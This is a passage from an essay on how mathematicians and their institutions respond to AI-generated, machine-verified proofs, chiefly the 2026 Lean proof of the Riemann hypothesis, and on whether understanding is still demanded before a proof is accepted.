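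The example is less persuasive than the argument, because Tao is an exceptional reader and others may have given up on Bourgain. An author could also mark the hard steps deliberately, and so could a machine. But the machine would have to identify the steps people find hard, which may not be the ones that took it the most computing. The referees' complaints suggest that the systems of 2026 did this badly. Tao adds that human authors can describe their false starts, while AI systems reveal little about how they found a proof.

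### Whether reading an explanation is enough

Moradifam thinks that even if machines learn to explain proofs well, mathematicians' understanding would change, because people have usually gained it by building or rebuilding an argument, and they would instead mostly interpret arguments that machines had built. He warns that readers may mistake a fluent explanation for their own understanding. Psychologists call a similar mistake the illusion of explanatory depth.

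Weinreich makes a stronger claim, that writing up an argument oneself is an irreplaceable step towards understanding it. His example is Tao's blog post on the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It is hard to see where the counterexample came from, and Tao disclosed that in explaining it he was reporting thoughts generated by an AI system. Weinreich compares this to a trick in which a novice plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves to the other board. The novice is sure of either a win and a loss or two draws, but has only passed on the grandmasters' moves.

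The comparison fits someone who forwards an explanation without following it, but not a reader who can afterwards adapt the argument or spot where it would fail. Mathematicians regularly reach that point with theorems they did not write up. Weinreich himself proposes that journals recognise anyone who shows the understanding expected of an author as a co-owner of the paper, even after publication. That would make no sense if only the writer could understand a paper. He is still right that most people learn an argument better by working it out than by reading it. This is a good reason for mathematicians to keep writing proofs, but no reason to refuse a machine's help in understanding one.

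### Which concepts people would still need

In a 2024 essay on automation, Venkatesh imagined a machine that masters mathematics as the program AlphaZero mastered chess. He worries partly that such machines may change which concepts mathematicians need. Counting prime factors is useful because it replaces separate checks for 3, 5, 6 and so on with one argument. Someone with a machine that did each check instantly would have less reason to learn it. Steiner's explanations also depend on such concepts, so if people stopped needing them to solve problems, they might lose the means of understanding the answers.

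Machines benefit from good concepts too. Checking numbers one by one cannot prove a statement about all whole numbers, and SAT solvers handled large chessboards far more easily once Bryant and colleagues encoded the idea of colour in a form the solvers could use. The danger may be that machines will come to rely on concepts that suit them but that people cannot hold in mind. It is hard to judge how likely this is because existing tests measure proofs rather than concepts. Abouzaid and colleagues consider producing useful definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving theorems, but they say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems can do it.

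## Whether unreadable proofs become readable

A proof that lacks a clear explanation today may get one later, as Paul Cohen's forcing argument in set theory did. If machine-certified proofs usually follow the same pattern, mathematicians in 2026 face only a delay in understanding them. The Riemann proof is a good test because many people started analyzing it the day it appeared.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

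Nobody had prepared Alpöge's code for readers. Only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained any comments, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Volunteers first used a program to delete everything the final theorems do not use, but they could remove at most about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had put into Lean before.

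Five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted *grh-lean*, a complete rewrite he had produced with colleagues and Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, and the new version takes one or two hours on a machine with 12 cores. Rubinstein finished testing it the next day, and all six kernels he used accepted it.

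At a line a minute, a person working full time could read the short version in about eight months; the long version would take 140 years. The short version isn't much longer than Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem. De Toffoli and Duede want a trained person to be able, in principle, to check a proof alone. That now looks possible for the Riemann hypothesis, if the person knows enough of the theory to follow what each line contributes.

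Sernau's group also posted an edition that is easier to read, with explanations and a guide to the files. It has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact edition. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this estimate is unreliable because Jay scaled it down from a figure of 250,000 pages that Alpöge later called a joke.

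Other people tried to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein wrote a study guide with Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, posting a 164-page version on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. It works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist and expert on Galois representations, which are among the proof's main tools. The next day, Olga Holtz posted a paper with a short derivation of the hypothesis from a single estimate about primes.

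### The argument in outline

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide that links each step to the Lean code, divides the argument into three parts. The first is an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The second uses this bound to show that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. The third uses a symmetry to exclude zeros with real part less than 1/2.

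The simplest of these sums is a weighted count of primes. For a given number y, it is the sum of log p × (y/n − 1) over all powers n ≤ y of primes p. For large y, the total is close to y log y − (1 + γ)y, where γ is about 0.577. Let G(y) be the difference between the total and this estimate. For y = 10 million, the total is about 145 million, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that G(y) is less than 150.

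The zeros of the zeta function determine G(y) almost completely. Each pair of zeros, mirror images across the real axis, adds a wave whose height grows like y to the power β, where β is the real part of the zeros. When every β is 1/2, the waves together never exceed about 0.046 × √y. A pair with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows much faster and would eventually exceed any limit such as y to the power 0.55.

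To exclude such a pair, it is enough to show that G(y) stays below the limit. No lower bound is needed, because a wave that sinks very low also rises very high. The proof establishes the upper bound only on stretches from Y to Y√Y, for arbitrarily large Y. That is enough because, for large Y, such a stretch contains many complete swings of any given wave.

The proof bounds a combination of sums similar to G(y), in which each prime also has a factor that depends on its remainder on division by some fixed number. A badly chosen combination might cancel the wave that would reveal a zero off the line, so the proof uses weights that prevent this. Ruling out zeros to the right of the line also rules out zeros to the left, because if ρ is a zero whose real part lies between 0 and 1, then 1 − ρ is one too.

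The hard part is the upper bound, which comes from the long chains of theta lifts that replace the repeated zeros in Stepanov's method. Stepanov's method counts zeros to limit the number of solutions from above, so it is natural that a method derived from it gives a bound in only one direction. Turning the chains into a bound also requires Galois representations, which encode the symmetries of the solutions of equations, and estimates from Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory.

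### What no person has checked

Rubinstein's guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper bound and two further estimates, which it proves from published theorems. It reduces the upper bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. It relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs.

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) shortens the derivation. Holtz works with inert primes, which stay prime in a chosen larger number system. For example, if one adds the square root of −1 to the whole numbers, 3 and 7 stay prime, but 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Holtz shows that one only needs to know an average of a sum over inert primes at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, because these samples lose no information about zeros to the right of the line. The remaining estimate then concerns a single space, in a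 form that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. But Holtz states that the arithmetic bound for the individual primes' contribution is "*not* derived here".

By the first week of December, people could read how the bound implies the hypothesis, which was always going to be the easier part to explain. Programs had checked the bound itself many times, but apparently nobody had published an account of it that a person had worked through from beginning to end. The 43-page version written with Gemini does not change this, since no mathematician had reviewed it by the end of November. The title of Holtz's paper is therefore a little overstated.

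The rest may well follow, because the proof seems to consist of mathematics that specialists already know. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. With Claude's help, Zador sorted the files of five formal proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 of them, more than any of the other four proofs, and 29 percent of its links join steps in different fields. These figures are rough, since Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the files automatically by their names and contents. But they fit the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the argument uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The proof is hard to understand because, although its pieces have experts, hardly anybody is an expert on all of them. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling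 the ideas to take years.

### Three other results of 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Better methods had reduced the 2 to about 1.3, and the hypothesis implied that nobody could bring it arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The proof was probably easier to simplify because refuting this hypothesis means giving a faster method. A reader who follows the method and counts its steps also learns why the hypothesis is false.

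The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was short from the start, but it was still puzzling. The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas or volumes near each point, is a nonzero constant. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (u, v) to (u − v², v). A counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so anyone can confirm one by multiplying out the determinant and substituting the two points. That calculation doesn't show how somebody could have found the map or why such maps exist. Tao's blog post offers an explanation, but it relays an AI system's thoughts, so it is harder to say how far people had come to understand the explanation for themselves.

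Mathematicians understand less of the Navier–Stokes proof than of the Riemann proof, although it is two months older. They understand what it establishes and the layered constructions of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa that it builds on. They have also had a written proof to read, whereas Alpöge gave them none. But the formal proof, which is the one that was checked, does not correspond to the written one, so someone who understood the written proof might still have to work out the formal one.

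Better writing might have helped with OpenAI's October manuscripts. On Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a writer who found most of them hard to read, even for experts. A colleague of this writer had asked Claude to rewrite the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, and got a better-written version. The writer wondered why OpenAI had not done the same. He predicted that people would eventually read and understand the proofs, fix them where necessary and write enlightening accounts of them, but said each step would take time.

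### Proofs that stayed opaque

Only some older computer proofs have become readable. In 1996 EQP, another program by William McCune, solved the Robbins problem, a question from the 1930s about whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The proof was a short chain of long equations with no visible plan. By 1998 the mathematician Bernd Dahn had reorganised it so that other mathematicians could follow it.

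Proofs that check large numbers of cases have changed less. Robertson and colleagues simplified the four-colour proof by cutting it to 633 configurations, but after fifty years it still needs a computer. Nobody can yet explain why there is no projective plane of order 10, or why the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured with two colours so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour, but those from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

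These cases suggest that whether a proof can be made readable depends more on its content than its length. Dahn could look for intermediate results in McCune's chain of inferences that made the proof intelligible. A search through cases has no such chain apart from the argument that the cases are complete, which people understood from the beginning. The Riemann proof is much longer than McCune's, but it also has a chain of inferences to work with, because it builds up theories and then uses them. In the first five days, Sernau's group could replace long derivations with shorter ones, which supports the comparison.

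A proof can also stay long even after people understand it thoroughly. Group theorists spent decades simplifying Feit and Thompson's 255-page proof, and the revised version, complete by 2000, fills two books.

### Theorems with no short proof

Logicians can prove that some theorems have no readable formal proof. Suppose there were a rule for calculating, from the length of any theorem, a limit on the length of its shortest formal proof. A machine could then decide whether any given statement is a theorem by checking every string of symbols up to that limit. If none proved the statement, it would not be a theorem. Behmann described this kind of procedure in his lecture, but the work of Church and Turing implies that none exists for any consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The rule therefore cannot exist, and for any limit that can be calculated, such as 10ⁿ symbols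 for a theorem of n symbols, some theorem's shortest proof is longer.

Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a theorem whose proofs are all too long to read. Let S be the statement "S has no proof with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols", in some fixed system of axioms. If S had such a proof, S would be false, and one could show this in the same system by writing out the proof and counting its symbols. The system would then prove both S and its opposite. So if the axioms are consistent, S is true. S also has a proof, because one can in principle check that no shorter string proves it. But every proof of S has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

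Yet the paragraph above explains why S is true. It can be short because it assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the axioms cannot prove. In 1936 Gödel announced the general result that stronger systems can make some proofs enormously shorter.

The damaged chessboard is a less artificial example. In 2004 Michael Alekhnovich published a proof that resolution, the basic rule of inference behind SAT solvers, needs exponentially long proofs to show that dominoes cannot cover large boards of this kind. A solver limited to that rule therefore cannot find a short proof, however clever its search. People who think of colouring the squares can prove the same result in two lines. A proof that is long in one system may therefore be long only because the right idea cannot be expressed in that system.

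The logical argument guarantees that every system has theorems without short proofs, but it does not show whether the four-colour theorem or the theorem about 7,825 is one of them. It is extremely hard to show that a particular theorem of ordinary interest has no short proof from the usual axioms of mathematics. The argument also does not establish Zeilberger's claim that most short statements have very long proofs, because it shows only that some theorems exceed any proposed limit, not that most do. But nobody can guarantee that every theorem has an explanation. The seven triples that contain 7,825 may happen to block every colouring for no reason simpler than the search.

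### More proofs than readers

Even a proof that could be explained can go unexplained because nobody has time to do it. Tao expects proofs to arrive faster than people can absorb them, a change he describes as a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". When proofs of hard theorems were rare, a field could spend years absorbing one before the next arrived. Tao adds that the strain began before AI, as the literature grew, proofs became longer and more specialised, and too few people were willing to referee.

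Suppose, using invented figures, that mathematicians can digest 50 major results a year and 400 arrive. The backlog grows by 350 a year and reaches 3,500 after ten years. If people dealt with the results in order, one that arrived then would wait 70 years, and one that arrived ten years later would wait 140. In practice people would choose the results that interested them, and most of the others would never be digested, rather than just digested late.

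AI systems also speed up part of the digestion. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck, and the same may soon be true of producing explanations. Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof, and three AI tools helped Rubinstein write 265 pages in two days. But somebody still has to read those pages, and in Tao's fourth stage mathematicians change how they work, which no tool can do for them.

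The Riemann proof is a poor basis for predicting how quickly people will understand the others, because it settled the most famous problem in mathematics, its author intends to explain it, and a company with an interest in its success assigned several researchers to shorten it. If each of the 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release needed a guide as long as Rubinstein's, mathematicians would have nearly 100,000 pages to read.

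## How far mathematicians and their institutions have given up the demand for understanding

If proofs arrive faster than people can read them, mathematicians will have to use many theorems whose proofs nobody has followed. Some writers think mathematicians have been getting used to this for fifty years. Gamburd describes a staircase leading down to proofs that nobody has followed at all, and Nguyen, in his reply in Proofs and Prompts, describes similar steps but welcomes them. The opposite view is that mathematicians have given up nothing, because they never wanted understanding as a guarantee of truth.

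The conduct of mathematicians, journals and prize-givers since 1976 is some evidence about which account is right. But "the demand for understanding" can mean that somebody must read a proof before anyone trusts the theorem, that somebody must be able to read it before it counts as a proof, or that people must understand it before they regard the work as finished.

### Reading before trusting

Deligne and Halmos would not rely on a proof they could not follow, but other mathematicians relied on the four-colour theorem. In 1943 Hugo Hadwiger had conjectured that if a network needs t colours, one can delete parts of it and merge neighbouring vertices until t vertices remain, all joined to one another. Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas proved the case of six colours in 1993. They showed that removing a single vertex from a smallest counterexample would leave a network that can be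 drawn without crossings. By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough for that network, and the removed vertex can take a fifth, so the counterexample would not have needed six. If the four-colour theorem were false, their theorem would be false too. Although they relied on the four-colour theorem, they were uneasy enough about its proof to start work on one of their own in the same year.

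According to the magazine Plus, the *Annals of Mathematics* amended its policy on computer proofs when it decided to print only the theoretical part of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. The editors say on the journal's *Editorial Board* page that they will consider computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems. Referees check the human part in the traditional way. They might not check the computer part line by line, but they look at how the authors have guarded against errors, for example through interval arithmetic, repeated calculations and "transparent surveyable code". The editors call code surveyable if an interested person can readily check that it does essentially what the authors claim. Tymoczko had used the word for a proof that a mathematician can look through and be convinced by. The editors apply it to the program, and accept that nobody may survey the program's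 output.

The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) similarly recommend that authors give enough detail for experts to validate the proof, and that independent researchers be able to examine all relevant calculations. Beyond that, the society lets each research community set its own standards. Refereeing was still slow at first, even for formal proofs. Panellists remarked in *Machine-Assisted Proofs* (2018) that Hales's original proof "took seven years not to be completely refereed", and that the article on his formal proof still took three. Formal proofs have had their own journal since 2024, according to the Annals of Formalized Mathematics' *Publishing policies*.

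In November 2026 people trusted the Riemann proof within a day, before anyone could have read it. A few days later Yates, a mathematician who writes for the public, discussed it on BBC radio as a proved theorem. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the proof's method to the "extended" Riemann hypothesis for certain families of number systems larger than the ordinary whole numbers. Axiom's result still depends on three published theorems.

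Masullo's 940-page attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far human reading has lost its place as the way to judge a proof. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents put the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the draft assumes what it sets out to prove. Conrad had read the draft for months without settling whether the method works. Although the proof was written for human readers, checking it by machine revealed more than reading it had.

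### Using the Riemann hypothesis

Anyone can now use the generalized Riemann hypothesis without reading its proof or knowing anything about theta lifts. One example is Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers, the forerunner of the random version that Fallis discussed. The hypothesis implies that every composite number n fails the test for some number no larger than 2(ln n)², a limit that Eric Bach found later. For a number with 100 digits, the limit is at most about 106,000. If n passes the test for every number up to the limit, this proves that n is prime. Until November, the proof depended on an unproved hypothesis. The change matters little in practice because mathematicians already had other tests that needed no hypothesis.

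Some results that assumed a form of the hypothesis still need that assumption. The powers of 2 leave every remainder from 1 to 10 on division by 11, but only 1, 2 and 4 on division by 7. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that infinitely many primes are like 11 in this way, provided that the hypothesis holds for the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. Alpöge's theorem does not cover those functions, and Axiom's extension covers only some families, so Hooley's result seems to keep its condition for now.

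Two weeks is too short for journals to have published papers that drop the words "assuming the Riemann hypothesis". A useful test of mathematicians' attitudes will be whether authors replace those words with a warning, such as a remark that the theorem depends on a proof that only machines have checked.

People still demand that somebody read a proof when no proof assistant has checked it, and this demand has become more explicit. In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. Sixteen people then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which came out on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, the European Mathematical Society (2026) welcomed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.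 The *Leiden Declaration* warns that AI systems can write plausible but wrong arguments that are hard to tell from correct ones, and insists that human authors alone are responsible for correctness, whatever tools they use.

### Reading before calling it a proof

Institutions seem never to have adopted the view that an argument is a proof only if a person can survey it. The American Mathematical Society's guidelines begin "As with all proofs in mathematics", and so treat computer-assisted proofs as proofs. The demand for surveyability came from philosophers such as Shanker, though even Tymoczko did not insist on it.

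Some people still demand that humans be able to understand a proof. De Toffoli and Duede put "proof" in quotation marks in the title of their article on the Riemann hypothesis. In *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026), the science writer Elise Cutts describes how people on social media played down the result by arguing that a heap of code no human can understand is not a proof. She also recalls that a year earlier the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had told the video channel 3Blue1Brown that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be a proof of the hypothesis, and added, "I just don't care that that exists."

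Ellenberg's two statements are distinct. Somebody who doesn't care that a formal proof exists may still agree that the theorem is now certain, and may use it. Ellenberg's objection is then about what he wants from a proof, and he could still hold it if everyone agreed to call Alpöge's code a proof. Cutts answers that anyone who accepts Lean as a reliable way to verify proofs has to accept that the code is a proof, which is the position of Arkoudas and Bringsjord.

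Other mathematicians want both a formal proof and a readable text. In an online discussion among category theorists, Capucci and Baez (2025) considered a test that Emily Riehl had proposed for mathematics by AI systems. As a participant described it, the system should supply a formal proof and a text in ordinary language, and human referees should vet both. John Baez expected trouble if university administrators or journal editors came to value formal proofs highly for their own sake, because people would then produce many rigorous proofs of results that are boring or that nobody understands. Under Riehl's test, a valid formal proof is not enough without a readable text.

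### Understanding before the work is done

Hadari and Koberda argue that mathematicians seldom had to write down the demand for understanding because a paper used to be evidence that its author had understood something, and that AI removes this presumption. They draw this conclusion from a case in late September 2026, when a journal asked one of them for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent author. He came to suspect that an AI system had written all of it. The author had disclosed using AI, but too vaguely for him to tell how much of the paper was the author's own. He found the paper unsettling, although he had no particular doubt that it was correct. Hadari and Koberda credit the mathematician Daniel Litt with a similar point, that institutions had relied on written mathematics as a sign of both progress and the writer's expertise.

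This explains a gap in the rules of the *Annals of Mathematics*, which do not require authors to understand their proofs. Under its *Submission Guidelines*, every manuscript must include a declaration of AI use, and authors should describe any idea or proof that an AI system contributed and say where it appears. Authors must be human, so Zeilberger could not list his computer as one there. They must also take full responsibility for the content, including its correctness. An author who had compared the formal statement with the intended one and run several checkers could honestly accept responsibility for the correctness of an argument they could not explain.

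The editors' older statement on computer-assisted proofs would still be an obstacle, since referees have to check the human part in the traditional way. The accounts of the Riemann proof that appeared in early December suggest how authors might meet this requirement. Rubinstein and Holtz derive the hypothesis from an upper bound that a person can read about, and Lean certifies the bound. This looks like the division between human reduction and machine check that the editors had in mind. But Appel, Haken and Hales had devised the calculations they gave to computers, whereas nobody devised most of what Lean checks here.

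The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine mathematicians, tried to fill the gap on 29 September. It formed after OpenAI responded to the Fields medallists' declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026), Martin Hairer, one of the nine, answers rumours that the group works for OpenAI. He says its members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

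AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) treats authors' understanding of their paper's argument as one of the profession's most important norms. The group wants a mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated result to publish it in the usual way and give talks. If nobody understands the result yet, the group wants the AI company to have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper, search the literature for earlier versions of its ideas, and formalize it as far as possible. The company should also publish the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost, and the number of similarly difficult problems the model failed to solve. It should then help pay for the work of understanding the proof, with independent non-profit bodies deciding who gets the money.

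AGMAI asks companies to release significant results as soon as possible, whereas Tao's rule is that nobody should publish a result unless they can give an expert talk about it. AGMAI therefore lets companies publish first and expects them to provide the understanding afterwards. This is a concession, though probably a sensible one, because if a company kept a correct proof to itself, other people would waste years on the same problem. AGMAI is also the first body of its kind to put in writing who is responsible for providing that understanding.

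The Leiden working group describes proofs as both giving the highest degree of certainty and conveying why their conclusions are true. The group suggests that professional organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in results from automated tools. But it lists this as one of several possible standards, beside formal verification, comparisons of theory with computation, and outside review before submission, so a journal could follow the recommendation by asking only for a formal proof. One member of the group, Bartosz Naskręcki, has since done more than the declaration asks by building an interactive atlas that links each part of the Riemann proof to its code.

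Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, treats the demand for understanding as separate from the question of truth. Klainerman, an editor of the *Annals*, writes that a proof validates a discovery, and that a machine's proof may establish a fact while offering little insight into why it holds. His example is the equation of degree five. Quadratic equations can be solved by a formula, and there are more complicated formulas for degrees three and four. Niels Abel proved that no formula built from arithmetic operations and roots solves every equation of degree five. Évariste Galois then connected the question with the symmetries among an equation's solutions. His theory also shows which particular equations can be solved in this way. For example, x⁵ = 2 can be, but x⁵ = x + 1 can't. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, although it settled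 the original question, but they teach Galois's theory to every student of algebra.

Abel's theorem is good evidence for the view that understanding was always an aim beyond proof, since nobody doubted the theorem before Galois explained it. But Abel and Galois each understood his own proof, so the case shows that mathematicians prefer a deeper explanation to a shallower one, but not what they do with a theorem that has no explanation.

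People who value understanding differ on how much it matters who finds the proof. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians often confuse fears for their jobs with the aim of research. He thinks research aims to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries, and that it is wrong to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. McBurnett quotes Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, who expect the competition to prove theorems first to end. They compare credit for theorems to gold in a city where visiting strangers can make as much of it as they like, and want recognition to go to people who explain, teach and synthesise.

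### The rules of the Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute has to decide what counts as a solution to the problems for which it offers a million dollars each. It published its current rules, dated September 2018, in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). A solution must satisfy these conditions before the institute will consider a prize:

1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute has published it. The institute may relax this condition if experts advise it that a published solution is likely to be correct.
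2. At least two years have passed since publication, during which the solution has survived "rigorous examination" by mathematicians around the world.
3. Mathematicians in general have come to accept it. To judge this, the institute may look at the number and quality of articles, books, conferences and awards that discuss the solution.

If the institute then thinks the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field. The institute does not accept submissions and expects to notice any plausible solution itself, so OpenAI's decision not to claim the Navier–Stokes prize has no effect on whether the institute considers the proof. The institute may also share the prize with people whose earlier insights were crucial, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa might argue that theirs were.

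The word "understanding" does not appear in these rules. Appel and Haken's proof would probably have met them, because a journal published it and mathematicians accepted the theorem, though few had read the papers. The Riemann proof does not meet them yet, because Alpöge has not published a paper. If a journal published one in 2027, the institute could award the prize in 2029 at the earliest.

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to the Riemann proof on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the announcement that a proof "had been found and formally verified" a moment of enormous historic significance. It also wrote that the path from there to the "required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It acknowledged that the prize rules dated from a time when computers and formal verification were much less developed, but considered their principles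 still valid. It said these principles concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

The rules require acceptance, and the institute now adds where that acceptance should come from, which it hardly needed to do when it wrote them. The only Millennium prize so far went to Grigori Perelman in 2010 for the Poincaré conjecture, and he declined it. He had posted his proof online and never sent it to a journal. Mathematicians accepted it after several groups had spent years working through it and publishing detailed accounts, so acceptance followed from understanding, whereas in November 2026 it came before understanding.

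Arguably, the institute is only applying its rules as written, since they require people to accept the solution and not just the theorem. Someone can believe the Riemann hypothesis because six kernels have verified a proof of it, and still have no opinion on whether the proof is a good one. An opponent could reply that the kernels checked the solution itself, more rigorously than any expert could. The wording is consistent with both readings, but the institute has sole discretion to interpret it, and its December statement leaves little doubt that it will look for human understanding.

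### What mathematicians say when asked

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking mathematicians directly whether an unread formal proof counts as a proof, or whether they would rely on one.

AGMAI received over 600 replies when it asked how AI companies should release results. It reports that a "clear plurality" supported its recommendations, which may be less than a majority. The respondents were self-selected, and the question concerned one case, in which OpenAI had announced many results without giving details.

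Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, and all answered before the Riemann proof. The result shows what is at stake for young mathematicians, but not whether they still demand understanding, because fear for a career can make somebody insist on it or give up on it.

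Two later projects may produce better evidence. Mark Hagen's *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026) invites long public answers and asks people about their position in the profession, so that readers can see how material interests affect opinions. Hagen does not present it as a rigorous survey. In November theHigherGeometer drew attention to an anonymous poll open only to people who have published in a mathematics journal in the past five years. They rate statements about AI from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and can add their own. The publication requirement keeps out most non-mathematicians, but also some new PhDs whose first paper is still under review. A statement such as "I would cite a theorem whose only proof is 17 million lines of Lean" would fit the poll's format.

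### Two readings of the record

The strongest evidence that mathematicians have given up the demand for understanding concerns how they decide to trust a proof. Deligne tied belief to understanding, whereas in November 2026 hardly anyone waited to understand the Riemann proof before believing it. But mathematicians gave up reading as a test of truth only as other tests, such as independent programs and formal proofs, improved. Standards of certainty rose throughout, so calling this a decline in rigour is misleading.

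In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that Tao co-wrote, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) say that after a kernel has accepted a proof, people still have to judge whether the formal statement is faithful to the problem, whether the result is new and significant, and whether outsiders have reviewed it. They also distinguish rebuilding a formal proof from independently reconstructing its mathematical argument. People had rebuilt the Riemann proof within days, but by early December no one had independently reconstructed its argument. Both methods can confirm a result, but reconstructing the argument also teaches people why the result holds, and mathematicians used to get confirmation and understanding together.

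The other reading is that the demand for understanding was never about truth, so better checking could not weaken it. This fits the views of Thurston, Klainerman and the Clay Institute, and it explains why people call for understanding more loudly now that proofs have become more certain. It does not fit Deligne, who spoke of believing a proof, or the referees who read proofs line by line because they had no better way to find mistakes. They wanted understanding partly in order to be certain, and that part of the demand has largely gone.

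This reading also has a weakness, which is that mathematicians can keep a demand forever if it never stops them from doing anything. They may sincerely go on praising understanding while they cite unread theorems and appoint people who count their results, which is close to what Doğan and Pachter say the profession did before AI. A stronger sign that the demand survives would be an institution withholding something valuable from a certified theorem because nobody could explain it. The *Annals* does not clearly do this, and AGMAI asks for payment rather than delay. The Clay Institute can withhold a million-dollar prize, the most famous one attached to a single theorem, and its December statement suggests that it intends to wait.
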